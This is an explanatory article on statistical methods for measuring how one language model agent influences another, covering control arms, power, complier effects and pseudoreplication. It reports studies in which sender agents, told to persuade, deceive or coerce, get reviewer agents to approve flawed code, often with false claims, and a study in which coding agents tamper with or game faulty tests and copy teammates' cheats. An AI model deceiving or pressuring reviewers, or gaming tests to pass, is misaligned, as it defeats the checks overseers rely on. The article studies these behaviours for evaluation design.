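# Statistical design of repeated-interaction evaluations for estimating influence between language model agents

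## What does it mean to measure influence between two language model agents?

A language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation. A language model agent is such a model inside software that lets it pursue a task over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the core of an agent as a loop in which the model plans, acts through whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and plans again. Many researchers use the word more loosely, for any model that takes part in a conversation, with or without tools. When two agents exchange messages, each reads what the other wrote, and this may change what it decides. Measuring influence means estimating the size of that change.

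The question matters because agents have begun to rely on each other's work. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents searched open-source software for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings. In another, an agent chose between routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The higher that rate, the worse the agent's choices. Similarly, an agent that reviews code is of little use if the agent that wrote the code can talk it out of its objections. Influence also matters between agents with different owners, and Reid and colleagues expect a company's agents to deal more and more with those of its suppliers and customers, whose interests differ from its own. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) built tests of both review and negotiation, including one in which two assistants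 bargain over a meeting time.

### The parts of an experiment

In the code-review test of Smith and colleagues, one agent submits code with a known security flaw and tries to get it approved. This agent is the sender, whose influence the experiment measures. The other agent checks the code against a written policy and approves or rejects it. This agent is the receiver, whose behaviour may change. (Other authors call the sender the persuader, peer or requester, and the receiver the target, judge or holder.) The two agents alternate, sender first, for at most eight turns, where a turn is one agent's message. A message and its reply make a round, so the conversation has at most four rounds. A run is the whole conversation, from a blank start to the receiver's final decision.

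An item is the question, scenario or task on which the agents interact, in this case the flawed piece of code. A replicate is a further run with the same models, item and instructions. An arm is one experimental condition, such as "the sender has instructions to persuade" or "the sender has no such instructions". Smith and colleagues ran 100 replicates in each arm.

Influence between two models depends a good deal on which one is the sender and which is the receiver. Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, had models label short texts, showed each model a dissenting answer from another, and scored the resulting shift on a scale from 0 to 1. On a sarcasm-detection task, Alibaba's qwen-72b moved Meta's llama-70b by 0.53, but llama-70b moved qwen-72b by only 0.13. Influence therefore needs to be measured for an ordered pair, with one model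 as sender and one as receiver. Four models form twelve ordered pairs, or sixteen if each model also meets a copy of itself. All the runs of one ordered pair in one environment form a cell.

### Why identical prompts give different answers

Measuring influence requires statistics because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely token. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which should make the output repeatable.

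In practice even that fails. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, computers round off when they add, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the order changes with the batch. This shifts the last digits of the probabilities, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, when given exactly the same prompt at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave differing outputs roughly a quarter of the time and Meta's llama3.1-8b under a tenth. Fixing the random seed does not solve the problem either. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of models playing a public-goods game, sent a seed with every request, but the service does not guarantee the same text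 for the same seed, and replaying a game did not reproduce its transcripts.

A single different token can change the rest of a model's output, because the model computes each new token from the text so far. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 programming tasks and found that repeats of a task often diverged within the first few percent of tokens and went on to different strategies. One agent solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks per run, even at temperature zero with nothing changed between runs. Repeated conversations between two agents can diverge even more, because a changed word from the sender also changes what the receiver reads.

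A single run shows very little, because the receiver might make the opposite decision if the run were repeated. An experiment can at best estimate the probability that the receiver approves.

### Two things called "rounds per pair"

Researchers use the word "rounds" for two very different designs. If a paper reports 100 rounds per pair of models, this can mean that two agents talked for 100 exchanges, each seeing the full history. It can also mean that the researchers ran the same short encounter 100 times, clearing the history after each run.

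Two agents continue an earlier interaction only if their prompts include a record of it; otherwise, they start afresh. A language model keeps nothing between requests, so the software has to add the record to each new prompt. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, for instance, every decision was a separate request, and each prompt listed what every player had contributed in every earlier round.

The word "round" means different things in different studies. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) use "30 rounds" to mean continued interaction. Eight copies of one model talked in changing pairs, with six turns to a conversation, and kept a memory of earlier conversations. Rounds are also continued interaction in the 38 games of *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026),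 most of which last ten rounds against the same player, with all previous moves visible. In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) count an entire negotiation between a buyer and a seller as one round. They report 1,737 of these negotiations, each with up to ten turns and its own winner or a draw. Laustsen and colleagues use "round" for a stage of the procedure, in which the receiver decides alone in round 1 and reconsiders in round 2.

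When the receiver remembers the conversation, further exchanges give it more arguments to read, a longer history with the sender, and more chances to give way. Zheng and colleagues compared their 30-round groups with copies of the model that had received the same briefings but never talked. The copies that had talked shifted about 0.18 rating points more per trait on a personality questionnaire unrelated to the discussion topic. This is a modest change in the agents themselves.

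Each fresh restart repeats the same encounter with an unchanged receiver, so more restarts only improve the researcher's estimate of how often that encounter ends in approval.

Asking more often can raise the approval rate even if the sender is no more persuasive. Suppose a receiver approves a request with probability 5% every time the sender asks, whatever either agent has said before. If the sender asks once per run, the approval rate is 5%, and restarting the run a thousand times only makes the estimate more precise. If the sender asks twice per run, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost double. A longer conversation is therefore a different treatment, and its results measure a different effect.

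Some designs mix the two. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiation, pairs of agents played ten separate games per condition, each with four linked rounds. One variant erased one agent's context after every round but kept its partner's, so each later round was a first meeting for the first agent and a continuation for its partner.

A good report counts encounters, rounds and repetitions separately. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) lists 4,080 negotiations in its main analysis, with 12,490 bargaining rounds in total and 15 repetitions of each condition. Each negotiation averages about three rounds, so a reader who mistook rounds for separate encounters would overstate the number of encounters about threefold. If a paper gives only one number, a reader can tell whether it counts rounds of the same encounter by checking whether the receiver's prompt in round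 two contains round one.

### Influence as a difference between two probabilities

A persuasive message followed by an approval looks like influence. It may be nothing of the kind, because the receiver might have approved anyway. Influence is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and for that the experiment needs runs in which the sender made no attempt. The influence effect is

effect = p₁ − p₀

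where p₁ is the probability that the receiver approves in the influence arm and p₀ is the probability that it approves in a stated comparison arm. Smith and colleagues define influence in this way for their review tests, as the shift in the approval rate against baseline runs. Laustsen and colleagues take the probability that a model picks a given label after hearing from its peer and subtract the probability that it picks the label alone. The value of p₀, and so the effect, depends on what the comparison arm contains, which is a difficult choice in its own right.

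The effect can be negative. Laustsen and colleagues found receivers that became more attached to their first answer after reading an objection, and they score this backfiring separately from positive shifts. In a plain difference the two can cancel, so the effect can be near zero even when a receiver moves toward the objection on some items and away from it on others.

If a receiver approves a flawed request in 5% of runs without influence and in 10% of runs with it, the effect is 5 percentage points. At those rates, a reviewer facing 1,000 flawed requests would approve 100 of them instead of 50. Approval rose by a similar amount, 5.72 points on average across three review environments, when Smith and colleagues instructed senders to coerce the receiver with threats and penalties. Individual transcripts would not reveal such an effect, because about half of the approvals under influence would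 have happened anyway, and a reader could not tell from the text which ones.

### What 100 runs per arm can show

Suppose a researcher runs this encounter 100 times in each arm, starting fresh each time. On average, the comparison arm will have 5 approvals and the influence arm will have 10. The counts in any actual study will vary around these averages, and the researcher needs to know by how much.

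Variance measures the scatter. It is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the variance of a single run is p(1 − p), which gives 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in the comparison arm and 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09 in the influence arm. Averaging n independent runs divides the variance by n. The variances of the two arms then add up, even though the effect is a subtraction, because chance in either arm can throw the difference off. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and its long-run average over many repetitions of the study:

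SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀) = √(0.09/100 + 0.0475/100) ≈ 0.037

The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, while the true effect is 5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error next to every evaluation score and gives the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Across repeated studies, about 95% of such intervals contain the true value. If our researcher observes exactly 5 and 10 approvals, the interval runs from −2.3 to +12.3 points, so the data are compatible both with no influence and with an effect more than twice the true one.

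By convention, researchers report an effect when the interval excludes zero. One of the two possible errors under this rule is a false positive, which occurs in about 5% of studies when the sender has no influence. That rate may be tolerable for one test, but evaluations of many models run many tests. Smith and colleagues had 54 cells for persuasion in their review environments. If persuasion had no effect in any of them, two or three would still be expected to show one by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that requires stronger evidence from each cell.

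The opposite mistake is to miss an influence that exists. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it is there. In the example, the estimate has to exceed roughly 1.96 × 3.7 = 7.3 points for its confidence interval to exclude zero, but estimates scatter around 5, so about 27% of them are large enough. Nearly three studies in four would report no significant influence from a sender that doubles the approval rate, and about one in nine would find no difference at all or a difference in the wrong direction.

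At this sample size, the quarter of studies that find the effect will usually exaggerate it. If the comparison arm has its expected 5 approvals, the influence arm must have at least 13 before the interval excludes zero, so the researcher reports an effect of at least 8 points when the true effect is 5.

A hundred runs per arm is realistic, and more than many studies can manage for each combination of models. Smith and colleagues used that number and calculated that their individual cells reach 80% power only for effects of roughly 13 to 25 percentage points. A cell with no significant effect could therefore easily come from a sender that doubles the approval rate from 5% to 10%.

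## What should the influenced agent be compared with?

In the earlier example, a receiver approved 5% of flawed requests without influence and 10% with it, but the comparison arm that produced the 5% was undefined. The researcher has to choose what happens in that arm, and the choice can change the size and even the sign of the measured effect. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) had an agent read an argument on a controversial topic and then do web research on something unrelated. It visited 16% more websites than an agent that first had a neutral exchange, but an agent that went straight to the task visited slightly more than either.

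Researchers mostly choose among four comparisons:

| Comparison | Explanations it removes | Explanations it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver's own first answer | The receiver's initial leaning on the item | Random change, second thoughts, the extra text, what the sender wrote |
| A second answer without a partner | Random change and second thoughts | The extra text, what the sender wrote |
| A neutral conversation of equal length | The length and form of the conversation | What the sender wrote, side effects of the neutral topic |
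| A sender with no instructions to influence | The ordinary content of the request | Everything that the instructions change in the sender's behaviour |

### The receiver's first answer

In the simplest design, the evaluator records the receiver's decision before and after the sender speaks. This compares each receiver with itself on the same item, so it does not matter that receivers approve some items more readily than others.

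Counting changed answers can make a sender with no effect look influential. Suppose a receiver approves a request with probability 10% each time it is asked, regardless of what the sender says. Between its answers before and after the sender's message, 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of runs will switch from rejection to approval, and another 9% will switch the other way. The count of changed answers will therefore be 18% of runs, and the sender will appear to have won over 10% of the receivers that began with a rejection. Subtracting the first approval rate from the second correctly gives about zero, because the two rates are equal on average.

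Any measure that ignores the direction of a change counts random variation in an agent's answers as change. Zheng and colleagues gave agents a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after a discussion and added up the absolute changes in five trait scores, for a total between 0 and 20. When they gave GLM-4.7-Flash the same questionnaire twice with no discussion, the total was 4.85. Random answers would give 5.67. The same check gave 0.55 for GPT-4.1-mini, so the amount of spurious change depends heavily on the model.

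Even a plain difference between the two approval rates has a weakness. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) points out that a model may change its answer simply because someone asks again. Jeong and colleagues found an extreme case when they had llama-3.1-8b take a position on a controversial topic, showed it an argument for the opposite position, and asked again after eight unrelated questions. The model switched sides in 66% to 81% of trials, depending on the style of argument, but it switched in 87% with no persuasion tactic. For gpt-4.1-nano, the figures were 63% to 69% with a tactic and 52% without, so the arguments added 12 to 18 points, but most of the changes would have happened anyway.

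### A second answer without a partner

The obvious remedy is an arm in which the receiver reconsiders alone. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), a study of debates in teams of ten agents, gives the agents in this arm the same revision prompt as the debaters, including their own previous answer, but leaves out the other agents' responses. The prompt may still push agents to change their answers, but it does this in both arms, so its effect cancels in the difference between them.

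Agents that reconsider alone change their answers a lot. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five agents built on GPT-4o answered 4,900 exam questions separately. The study kept 1,040 questions on which they disagreed, which gives 5,200 combinations of agent and question. Each combination then went through three separate continuations. In one the agent reconsidered alone, in another it saw only the other agents' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well. Only 3,277 combinations, or 63%, were stable when the agent reconsidered alone. (The agents were probably less sure than usual, since these were the questions that divided them.)

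The study calculates a conformity rate among those 3,277 stable combinations to exclude agents that would have changed anyway. But if answers are random, one stable continuation does not show that an agent would have kept its answer. If every agent changed its answer with probability 37%, whatever it read, 63% of combinations would look stable in the solo continuation, and 37% of these would still change in the continuation with peers. The apparent conformity rate would be 37%, even though the peers had no effect. It is safer to calculate the rate of change over all combinations in each arm, then subtract the solo rate from the rate with peers.

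Two conditions can produce the same rate of answer changes through different processes. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra and Thukral (2026) compared debate with the same number of rounds of solitary reflection. They made the model pick an answer before it wrote out its reasons, then checked whether this early pick matched its final answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, among responses that changed the answer, the two matched in 65.4% of cases after debate and 22.3% after reflection. This model had therefore usually switched before it began writing its reasons in debate, but mostly switched while writing them in reflection. Across the three models tested, debate also produced unanimous wrong answers more often than reflection, by 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points.

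An agent that reconsiders alone reads less text than one that also reads a partner's messages, and extra text can affect a model regardless of its content. *The Cost of Consensus* therefore adds an arm that replaces the other agents' reasoning with noise. If debaters change more than agents that read noise, the content of the messages is a more likely cause than the extra text.

### A neutral conversation of equal length

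When the sender speaks before an unrelated task, a neutral conversation is the natural control for the extra text. Jeong and colleagues tested for "persuasion propagation", in which an attempt to persuade an agent on one topic changes how it works on another. In the persuasion arm, the agent (gpt-4.1-nano in the main experiments) read a one-sentence argument against its stated position. It then had to say whether it agreed, restate the position, and name a consideration it would apply in future. The neutral arm had the same number of turns but no persuasive content, and a third arm had no conversation. For web research, there were 750 runs with persuasion and 150 in each of the other arms.

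| Average per run | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, seconds | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Web research, websites visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Coding, seconds | 21 | 51 | 25 |

Persuasion lengthened web research by 56% and halved coding time relative to the neutral arm. Relative to no conversation, it lengthened web research by only 15% and coding by about four seconds. The effect on websites visited was +0.34 against the neutral arm (95% interval 0.14 to 0.54) and −0.05 against no conversation, which is well within chance. On most of these measures, the persuaded agents behaved much like agents with no prior conversation, while agents in the neutral arm differed from both.

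Jeong and colleagues use the neutral arm as their main comparison because it holds the amount of prior conversation fixed. This is reasonable for testing whether persuasive content matters once a conversation has taken place. But it assumes that the neutral conversation is representative of neutral conversations in general, and any text might change a model's behaviour. An experiment with several neutral topics could check how much the result depends on the topic. Jeong and colleagues also report the arm without conversation, which lets readers check whether the neutral conversation itself changed behaviour.

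It also seems doubtful that a change of opinion caused the change in behaviour. The argument changed the agent's stated position in 491 of the web research runs and left it unchanged in 259. The average times were 95 and 98 seconds, respectively.

### Talking to others and reasoning alone

Even a neutral conversation involves a partner, and Zheng and colleagues wanted to know how conversation itself affects an agent. In their experiment, SocCogEval, each group consists of eight copies of an agent, all running on Qwen3-122B with the same system prompt and settings. Four copies receive one private briefing and four receive another, and each copy talks only with those that received the same briefing. In the Greenfield scenario, they sit on a committee that divides $10 million in community grants. One briefing focuses on education and the other on wellbeing and green space. In the Riverton scenario,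 they divide a company's $5 million budget for adopting AI between areas such as automation and staff training.

The outcome, which Zheng and colleagues call drift, is the total change on the personality questionnaire. In the main arm the copies talked for 30 rounds. Three other arms matter here:

- **Briefing only.** The copies receive the briefings but never talk.
- **Neither.** The copies receive no briefing and never talk.
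- **Solo generation.** The copies receive the briefings and then work alone for 30 rounds. In each round an agent reasons about the budget, reconsiders from another angle, and states its current view. The prompts forbid it to address or imagine another person. The arm uses as many model calls as the conversations, 720 per group plus 240 to update the agents' memories.

The groups that talked drifted by 1.680 units in Greenfield and 1.625 in Riverton. How much of that to put down to conversation depends on the comparison:

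| Drift of the talking groups, minus | Greenfield | Riverton |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (change from their own first answers) | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Drift with briefing only | 0.917 | 0.912 |
| Drift with neither briefing nor conversation | 0.492 | 0.646 |
| Drift with briefing and solo generation | 0.230 | 0.200 |

Nearly half of the raw change also appears in copies that only waited between the two questionnaires. These copies answered at a temperature of 0.7, so their answers varied at random. Subtracting the change in the briefing-only arm leaves the headline results of 0.917 and 0.912, which are the 0.18 points per trait mentioned earlier, added up over five traits. Exact tests that compare whole groups give p-values of 0.0008 and 0.0039, which are the probabilities of gaps at least this large if the arms did not differ.

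Most of this gap appeared even without a partner. Solo generation raised drift over the briefing-only arm by 0.688 in Greenfield (p = 0.016) and 0.713 in Riverton (p = 0.008), about three quarters of the increase from conversation. The additional drift from conversation over solo generation, 0.230 and 0.200, was not statistically significant (p = 0.143 and 0.392). So 30 rounds of conversation clearly changed the agents compared with no activity, but 30 rounds of writing alone changed them nearly as much.

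A partner effect of zero and one of 0.4 are both plausible, so these results do not show that the partner adds nothing. The solo arm had only five groups per scenario and the talking arm eight, and the 95% interval for Greenfield runs from −0.03 to 0.48, more than half of the headline effect. The average remainder over the two scenarios is 0.215, with a standard error of about 0.11 calculated from the published results for each group. The arms are also incompletely matched, because the older conversation runs did not record how much text the agents produced. The solo arm was run only for Qwen3-122B. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash drifted by 1.645 and 1.289 units more with conversation than with the briefing only, but without a solo arm it is unknown how much of that extra drift would have occurred without a partner.

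The estimated effect of conversation is smaller when the comparison arm has neither briefing nor conversation than when it has the briefing alone, because the briefing reduced drift, by 0.425 in Greenfield. Perhaps the briefing gave the agents a steadier role to answer from, although the arm without it had only three groups. Comparing briefed agents that talk with unbriefed agents that do not mixes two changes that have opposite effects on drift, so the arms should differ in only one respect.

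Subtracting the control arm's change also does not fully remove random change from a measure that ignores direction. Random variation inflates the absolute changes of an agent that has not moved but partly cancels out for one that has, so the difference between the arms understates the shift. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the questionnaire at temperature zero, drift in the briefing-only arm fell to exactly zero and the effect of conversation rose to 1.227 in Greenfield and 1.094 in Riverton.

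### A sender with no instructions to influence

Agents that review each other's work always have a partner, so the practical comparison is between a partner that is trying to influence them and an ordinary one. Smith and colleagues keep the sender in both arms and change its instructions. Their five environments are three review tasks (data-protection compliance, code, and research methods), a negotiation over a meeting time, and a forum where two agents share research. The first four environments pair each of six sender models with each of three receiver models, giving 18 ordered pairs. The forum uses a different set of models.

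In the three influence arms, the sender is told to get its request approved through persuasion, deception or coercion, with one tactic per arm. Persuasion means changing the receiver's preferences with arguments and framing, deception means giving it false beliefs, and coercion means threatening or imposing penalties. The coercion arm also gives the sender extra tools to use as leverage. In the comparison arm, the sender makes the same request, may not argue for it, and accepts the receiver's decision. All three influence arms share one set of comparison runs. This saves money, but if those runs happen to contain unusually few approvals, all three effects will be overestimated.

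This comparison removes the effect of the request's merits and of the sender's identity. Receivers respond to which model is sending, even when it makes no attempt to persuade. Google's gemma-4-31b-it approved 9.2% of flawed requests from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the comparison arm and 18.7% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. A researcher who compared Gemini's influence runs with Sonnet's comparison runs would therefore find an effect of 9.5 points even if Gemini's attempts to persuade had no effect. The comparison runs have to come from the same ordered pair of sender and receiver as the influence runs.

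The measured effect includes everything else that differs between the arms. The comparison sender is not allowed to argue for its own request, which makes it more passive than most colleagues, human or artificial, so the effect includes ordinary advocacy. The influence runs also give the receiver more chances to approve, because they continue after a rejection while the comparison runs stop at the first decision. Senders do not always follow their instructions either. They were told not to invent facts when persuading, yet 57% of persuasion runs in the review environments contained a false claim, against 3.5% of comparison runs. The result therefore measures the effect of telling a model to persuade, which is not the same as the effect of honest persuasion.

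With those qualifications, the effects are large. Averaged over the three review environments, the instruction to persuade raised approvals by 19.0 percentage points, the instruction to deceive by 31.4 and the instruction to coerce by 5.9. (The 5.72 points given earlier for coercion come from an analysis that caps the number of runs per cell.) The effects varied a lot between environments. For example, coercion had no effect in the data-protection review but added 14.6 points in the code review. On the research forum, persuasion raised by 21.4 points the share of runs in which the receiver moved in the sender's preferred direction.

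The scheduling results show that the estimated effect also depends on which outcome is measured. Senders instructed to persuade got their preferred slot in 36.3% of runs, up from 2.7%, but 34.9% of their negotiations ended with no meeting. On a score that gives 1 for the preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one and 0 for a bad one or no deal, the average effect of persuasion was about zero.

### The effect of an instruction and the effect of an attempt

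Some senders refuse to do what the influence prompt asks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, refused in 95% of its coercion runs. An average over all runs understates the effect of coercion when it happens, but the researcher cannot simply drop the refusals. Smith and colleagues report three different quantities to answer three different questions.

The *assignment effect* is the approval rate in all runs with the influence prompt minus the rate in all comparison runs. Because the researchers decide which runs get the prompt, only the prompt and the stopping rule differ systematically between the arms. The assignment effect estimates how much deploying a sender with this prompt changes the approval rate, with refusals included.

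The *effect among runs with an attempt* is estimated using only the influence runs in which the sender made the attempt and broke none of the other rules. These are compared with comparison runs that pass a similar filter.

The *complier average causal effect* tries to recover the effect of an attempt without discarding any runs. Imagine sorting runs by what the sender would do in each arm. In a share *a* of runs it would attempt influence with or without the prompt. In a share *c* it would do so only with the prompt, and statisticians call these runs compliers. In the rest it would never do so. Now make two assumptions:

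1. No sender attempts influence only when it lacks the prompt. This is called monotonicity.
2. The prompt affects the receiver's decision only by causing an attempt. This is called the exclusion restriction.

Under the second assumption, the prompt makes no difference to the runs that always or never contain an attempt. The whole rise in approvals must come from the compliers, so

assignment effect = c × (effect of an attempt among compliers)

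The share of runs with an attempt is *a* without the prompt and *a + c* with it, so the rise in attempts is exactly *c*. Dividing by it gives

effect of an attempt among compliers = assignment effect ÷ rise in attempts

For coercion, no comparison run contained a threat and 61.6% of the prompted runs did. The assignment effect of 5.9 points divided by 0.616 is about 9.6, or 9.5 before rounding. In 1,000 prompted runs there would be 59 extra approvals and 616 runs with threats, and the formula credits all 59 to the 616. The full results for the review environments, in percentage points, are:

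| Instruction | Assignment effect | Effect among runs with an attempt | Complier effect | Rise in attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 19.0 | 18.0 | 20.4 | 93.1 |
| Deceive | 31.4 | 34.3 | 41.7 | 75.3 |
| Coerce | 5.9 | 13.1 | 9.5 | 61.6 |

The three estimates nearly agree for persuasion, because almost every sender that had the prompt tried to persuade, but they differ widely for coercion. The assignment effect is the smallest because it averages over many runs without threats. The filtered estimate of 13.1 is higher than the complier effect because of selection. The filter keeps 20% of the coercion runs and 91% of the comparison runs, and whether a run passes depends on how the conversation went. A sender might make threats only after a rejection, so threats would appear mostly in conversations that were already going badly. Dropping runs in which the sender broke a rule can bias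 the sample in the opposite direction. The two filtered groups therefore differ in more than the attempt, and a larger sample would not correct this.

The complier effect avoids this selection, but its second assumption, that the prompt works only through threats, fails. If it held, prompted runs without a threat would have the same approval rate as comparison runs, but their rate was about 6 points higher. The formula counts this whole difference as an effect of the threats, although some of it probably comes from the extra chances to approve and some from sender behavior that the researchers' measure of a threat does not capture.

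A rough correction removes the contribution of the prompted runs that had no threat. These were about 38% of the prompted runs, so they contributed 0.384 × 6 ≈ 2.3 of the 5.9 points. Dividing the remaining 3.6 points by 0.616, the share of runs with threats, gives about 6, which agrees with the adjusted figure that Smith and colleagues report. Even this may be too high, because the runs with threats also had extra chances to approve. If those chances added the same 6 points there, almost none of the effect would come from the threats themselves. However, the runs without threats came mostly from two Claude models, so it is hard to say whether the same 6 points apply to the other senders.

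The first assumption is less of a concern for coercion, since senders without the prompt never made threats. The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. If any coercive act counts, including using a tool without stating a threat, attempts rise by 69.2 points and the complier effect falls to 8.5. For deception, four of the estimates for single ordered pairs were above 100 percentage points, which is impossible for a change in a probability. Only one was too far above 100 to be sampling error, but that is enough to show that the assumptions do not hold everywhere.

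For coercion, the assignment effect of 5.9 points is the most trustworthy of the three estimates, provided the reader treats it as the combined effect of the prompt, tools and extra turns.

### Exposure that the researcher assigns

When agents interact freely, whether one is exposed to an influence depends on what the others do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports both comparisons among freely interacting agents and properly controlled comparisons. In its 17 experiments, coding agents received problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass, along with a rule against tampering with tests or writing code to fit them. Breaking the rule to pass the test counted as cheating.

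In the best-known result, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. These figures appear to come from an experiment in which teams of 4 or 16 agents could read what their real teammates had submitted in earlier rounds. If so, the experimenters did not assign which agents saw a cheat. Teammates work on the same problem, and some problems may lead to more cheating than others, so the problem itself could explain part of the difference.

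This alone can produce a large gap. Suppose that no agent influences another, and that every agent cheats with probability 90% on half of the problems and 2% on the other half. In teams of four, an agent with at least one cheating teammate is almost certainly working on a problem with the 90% rate. About 85% of such agents would cheat, compared with 2% of agents with no cheating teammates.

Other experiments by Vaid rule this explanation out because they used a planted record of teammates' work. Each condition used the same problems and fresh sessions of the same model, and only the contents of the record differed, which serves the same purpose as random assignment. With no accepted cheats in the record, 44% of gpt-5.6-luna agents, 9% of gpt-4.1 agents and 17% of gpt-5.6-terra agents cheated. A single accepted cheat raised these rates to 96%, 86% and 58%, with 78 agents per condition. Exposure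 therefore raised cheating rates by 41 to 77 points in these models, and the 90-point gap between 94% and 4% is not an estimate of that effect.

The comparison rate of 44% for gpt-5.6-luna is surprisingly high. Vaid traced much of the early cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which told agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. With this sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone (44%) cheated. In a team condition with an empty record but without the sentence, 4 of 68 (6%) did. In another experiment, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected. That rate is far above 6% but somewhat below 44%, so whether it looks like contagion depends on the comparison.

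Planted records can also separate the effect of a message's content from that of its source. Vaid found that 84 of 84 agents copied an accepted cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the identical cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Most of the effect here therefore did not depend on attributing the cheat to a teammate. The balance between content and source may differ elsewhere, since Batra and Thukral found that attributing the same text to the receiver instead of another agent substantially changed its influence.

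Vaid's other widely quoted comparison comes from 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated in 44% of cases, and the rest in 2%. Here too, exposure arose largely on its own. Vaid planted one cheater in each network, but most of the other cheating neighbours were ordinary agents responding to their own surroundings. In half of the design, honest agents also posted warnings about the faulty test. An agent in a network without warnings was more likely to have a cheating neighbour and also more likely to cheat regardless of what its neighbours did, which widens the gap between exposed and unexposed agents.

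The researcher decided which networks had warnings, so comparing networks with and without them does rest on assignment. Three rounds after the first agents had responded to the planted cheat, 30% of agents cheated in the networks without warnings and 12% in the networks with them. The position of the planted cheater allows a second comparison of this kind. Every position in the clustered networks is equivalent at the start, so comparing the cheater's six neighbours with agents further away, in the first round after the cheat and before it can spread, would estimate the effect of one cheating neighbour.

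## What counts as one independent observation?

Vaid's 12 networks contained 3,072 agents in total, and each network either had warnings or did not. The standard error depends on n, the number of independent observations. Setting n to 3,072 may greatly overstate the precision that 12 networks can give.

The same problem arises with two agents. Suppose a researcher runs the code review 100 times and asks the receiver after each of four rounds whether it leans towards approval. This gives 400 answers, but the four answers within a run are linked in a way that answers from separate runs are not. A receiver that leans towards approval after round two probably did so after round one, and it still has the earlier messages in its context. If the sender had happened to open with a weaker argument, all four answers might have been different. Agents in a group are linked in a similar way within a run,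 because one agent's unusual argument can reach all the others.

### Pseudoreplication

Hurlbert (1984) named this mistake in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. Pseudoreplication means testing for a treatment effect as if the data contained independent replicates when the treatment had only one experimental unit, or when the replicates depend on each other. Hurlbert found it in 48 of 101 ecological studies that used significance tests. The experimental unit is the smallest thing that receives a treatment independently. In most influence experiments this is the run, because the researcher instructs the sender once and those instructions apply to the whole run.

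One of Hurlbert's examples shows why collecting more data does not help. One half of a field has 52 beetles per square metre and the other has 50. A researcher sprays one half with a herbicide that has no effect on beetles, counts beetles at several spots in each half, and runs a standard test at the 5% level. The test wrongly finds an effect 6% of the time with 3 spots per half, 16% with 30, and 88% with 300. It correctly detects that the halves differ, but the herbicide is not the reason. If the researcher instead sprays many small plots chosen at random, the rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

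Hurlbert's three main types all have equivalents in agent experiments:

| Type | Field experiment | Agent experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Many samples from one treated pond and one untreated pond | One long conversation per arm, with every message as a data point |
| Temporal | Samples from the same pond on successive dates | Successive rounds of one run |
| Sacrificial | Several ponds per treatment, with all samples pooled | Several runs per arm, with all agents or messages pooled |

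Separate runs may also not be independent. Hurlbert describes aquarium experiments in which all the tanks in one treatment share a filtration system, so one breakdown affects them all. Something similar happened in SocCogEval, the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. For DeepSeek-V3, one of the additional models, the runs with conversation used the model name "deepseek-chat", and the selected runs without conversation used "deepseek-v4-flash". If these were different versions, no number of runs could separate the effect of conversation from the effect of the version. Alternating between the two arms during data collection protects against this, because a change of version or server then affects both.

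### The design effect

The effect of dependence on precision has a simple formula when all runs are the same size. Suppose there are k runs with m observations each. Every observation has variance σ², any two from the same run have correlation ρ, and observations from different runs are uncorrelated. The intraclass correlation ρ is also the share of the total variance that lies between runs.

The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. One run has m variances of σ² and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance ρσ², so

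variance of one run's sum = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The runs are independent, so the sum over all k of them has k times this variance. Dividing the sum by km gives the mean, which divides the variance by (km)²:

variance of the mean = σ²/(km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

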